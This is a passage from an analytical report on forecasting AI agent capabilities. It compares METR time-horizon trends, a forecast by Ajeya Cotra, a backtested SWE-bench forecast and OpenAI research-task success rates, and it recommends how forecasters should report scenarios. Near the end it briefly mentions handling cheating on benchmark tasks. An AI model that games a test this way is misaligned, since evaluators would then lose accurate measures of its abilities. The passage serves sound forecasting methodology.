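METR's original paper allows a direct test of the long series against recent data. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes in early 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. The table projects both rates forward nine months, to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

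| Forecast or result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, since 2019 | 2.0 hours |
| Three- to five-month doubling, since 2024 | 2.9 to 6.6 hours |
| Measured, on the original suite | 4.8 hours |

The forecast fitted to the six recent points was much more accurate than the one fitted to the whole series. Three months later, Opus 4.6 was above even the fastest of these forecasts. But this amounts to only one test, since all later models benefited from the same change in training methods. An analyst who had extrapolated from a brief spurt in some other year might have done worse.

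Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, tried to weigh both trends in a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how the long trend implied a record horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress seemed faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then measured Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. From there, even the slowest of METR's three trends reaches 38 hours by the end of the year, and the fastest reaches 157.

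In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. They backtested each method on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. The method they chose predicts a model's chat rating from its release date, then converts the rating into a benchmark score. For the start of 2026, they forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified of 87% for the best AI agents and 54% for agents with simple software around the model.

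By then, the best score a major developer had reported was about 81%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 74% with a minimal agent. The first forecast was 6 points too high and the second about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the growing amount of compute that models use when answering. That may explain the second error, since newer models need less help from the software around them. The method had passed its backtest, but the backtest used 2024 models, so it couldn't show how much that need would change.

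### Recent data or the long series

A shorter series gives a less precise slope. If models appear at a steady rate, the earlier formula implies that cutting a seven-year series to its last two years multiplies the slope's standard error by about 6.5. But if the pace changed in 2024, the longer series averages the new rate with an older one.

METR's trend since 2019 implies 1.9 doublings a year and its trend since 2024 implies 4.1, a difference that looks too large to be noise alone. If a recent trend used eight models spread evenly over two years, and each horizon were typically off by a factor of two, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.6 doublings a year. The difference between METR's trends is nearly four times that. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because it assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody chose 2024 because growth looked fast from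 then on.

The long series is still useful because a recent burst of progress may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful results) took up a sizable share of developers' compute and could no longer grow much faster than the total. If this is right, the trend since 2024 reflects a temporary catch-up, and the rate since 2019 may be a better guide to the next few years.

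Data from actual research work don't clearly favor a slowdown. Naam notes that, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that this length has grown much more slowly than METR's trend implies. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports gains on longer tasks, where agents succeed less often. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

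By October, agents were therefore doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If success follows a logistic curve, the length of task that agents can do at a fixed success rate in this range doubled about every three to five months, which is close to METR's recent trends. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed over those months. The task lengths are also much shorter than on METR's suite, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a 167-hour benchmark horizon as the ability to do a month of ordinary research.

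### What a forecaster should report

For software tasks like METR's, the trend since 2023 is the most sensible central estimate. It includes both the flat period and the fast one, and its doubling time barely changed when METR added models up to April 2026. The trend since 2024 relies on fewer models and starts in the range where horizons grow most easily. The trend since 2019 did poorly in 2025, but it remains a reasonable slow scenario.

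If the time horizon at 50% success starts at 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches 167 hours in June 2027 on the trend since 2023, in January 2027 on the trend since 2024, and in February 2028 on the trend since 2019. A forecaster can report all three dates as scenarios, but they don't form a confidence interval. With the start date fixed at 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time alone gives a range from March to October 2027. Errors in the starting level would widen that range.

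The forecaster should also name the task suite, say whether the fit uses all models or only record-setters, and explain how it treats cheating. If removing one model or changing the growth curve moves the date by more than a few months, readers need to see the alternative date. A forecast that uses unreleased models should appear beside one based on public models, since outsiders can usually check only the public one.

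METR's January 2026 suite can't confirm any of the three dates, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. A suite with longer tasks could, but METR's previous change of suite reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. As with a repaired benchmark, an analyst should link the two suites through models tested on both before extending the old trend. Comparing a six-month forecast with results on the new suite would then show fairly soon which of the three rates is closest.
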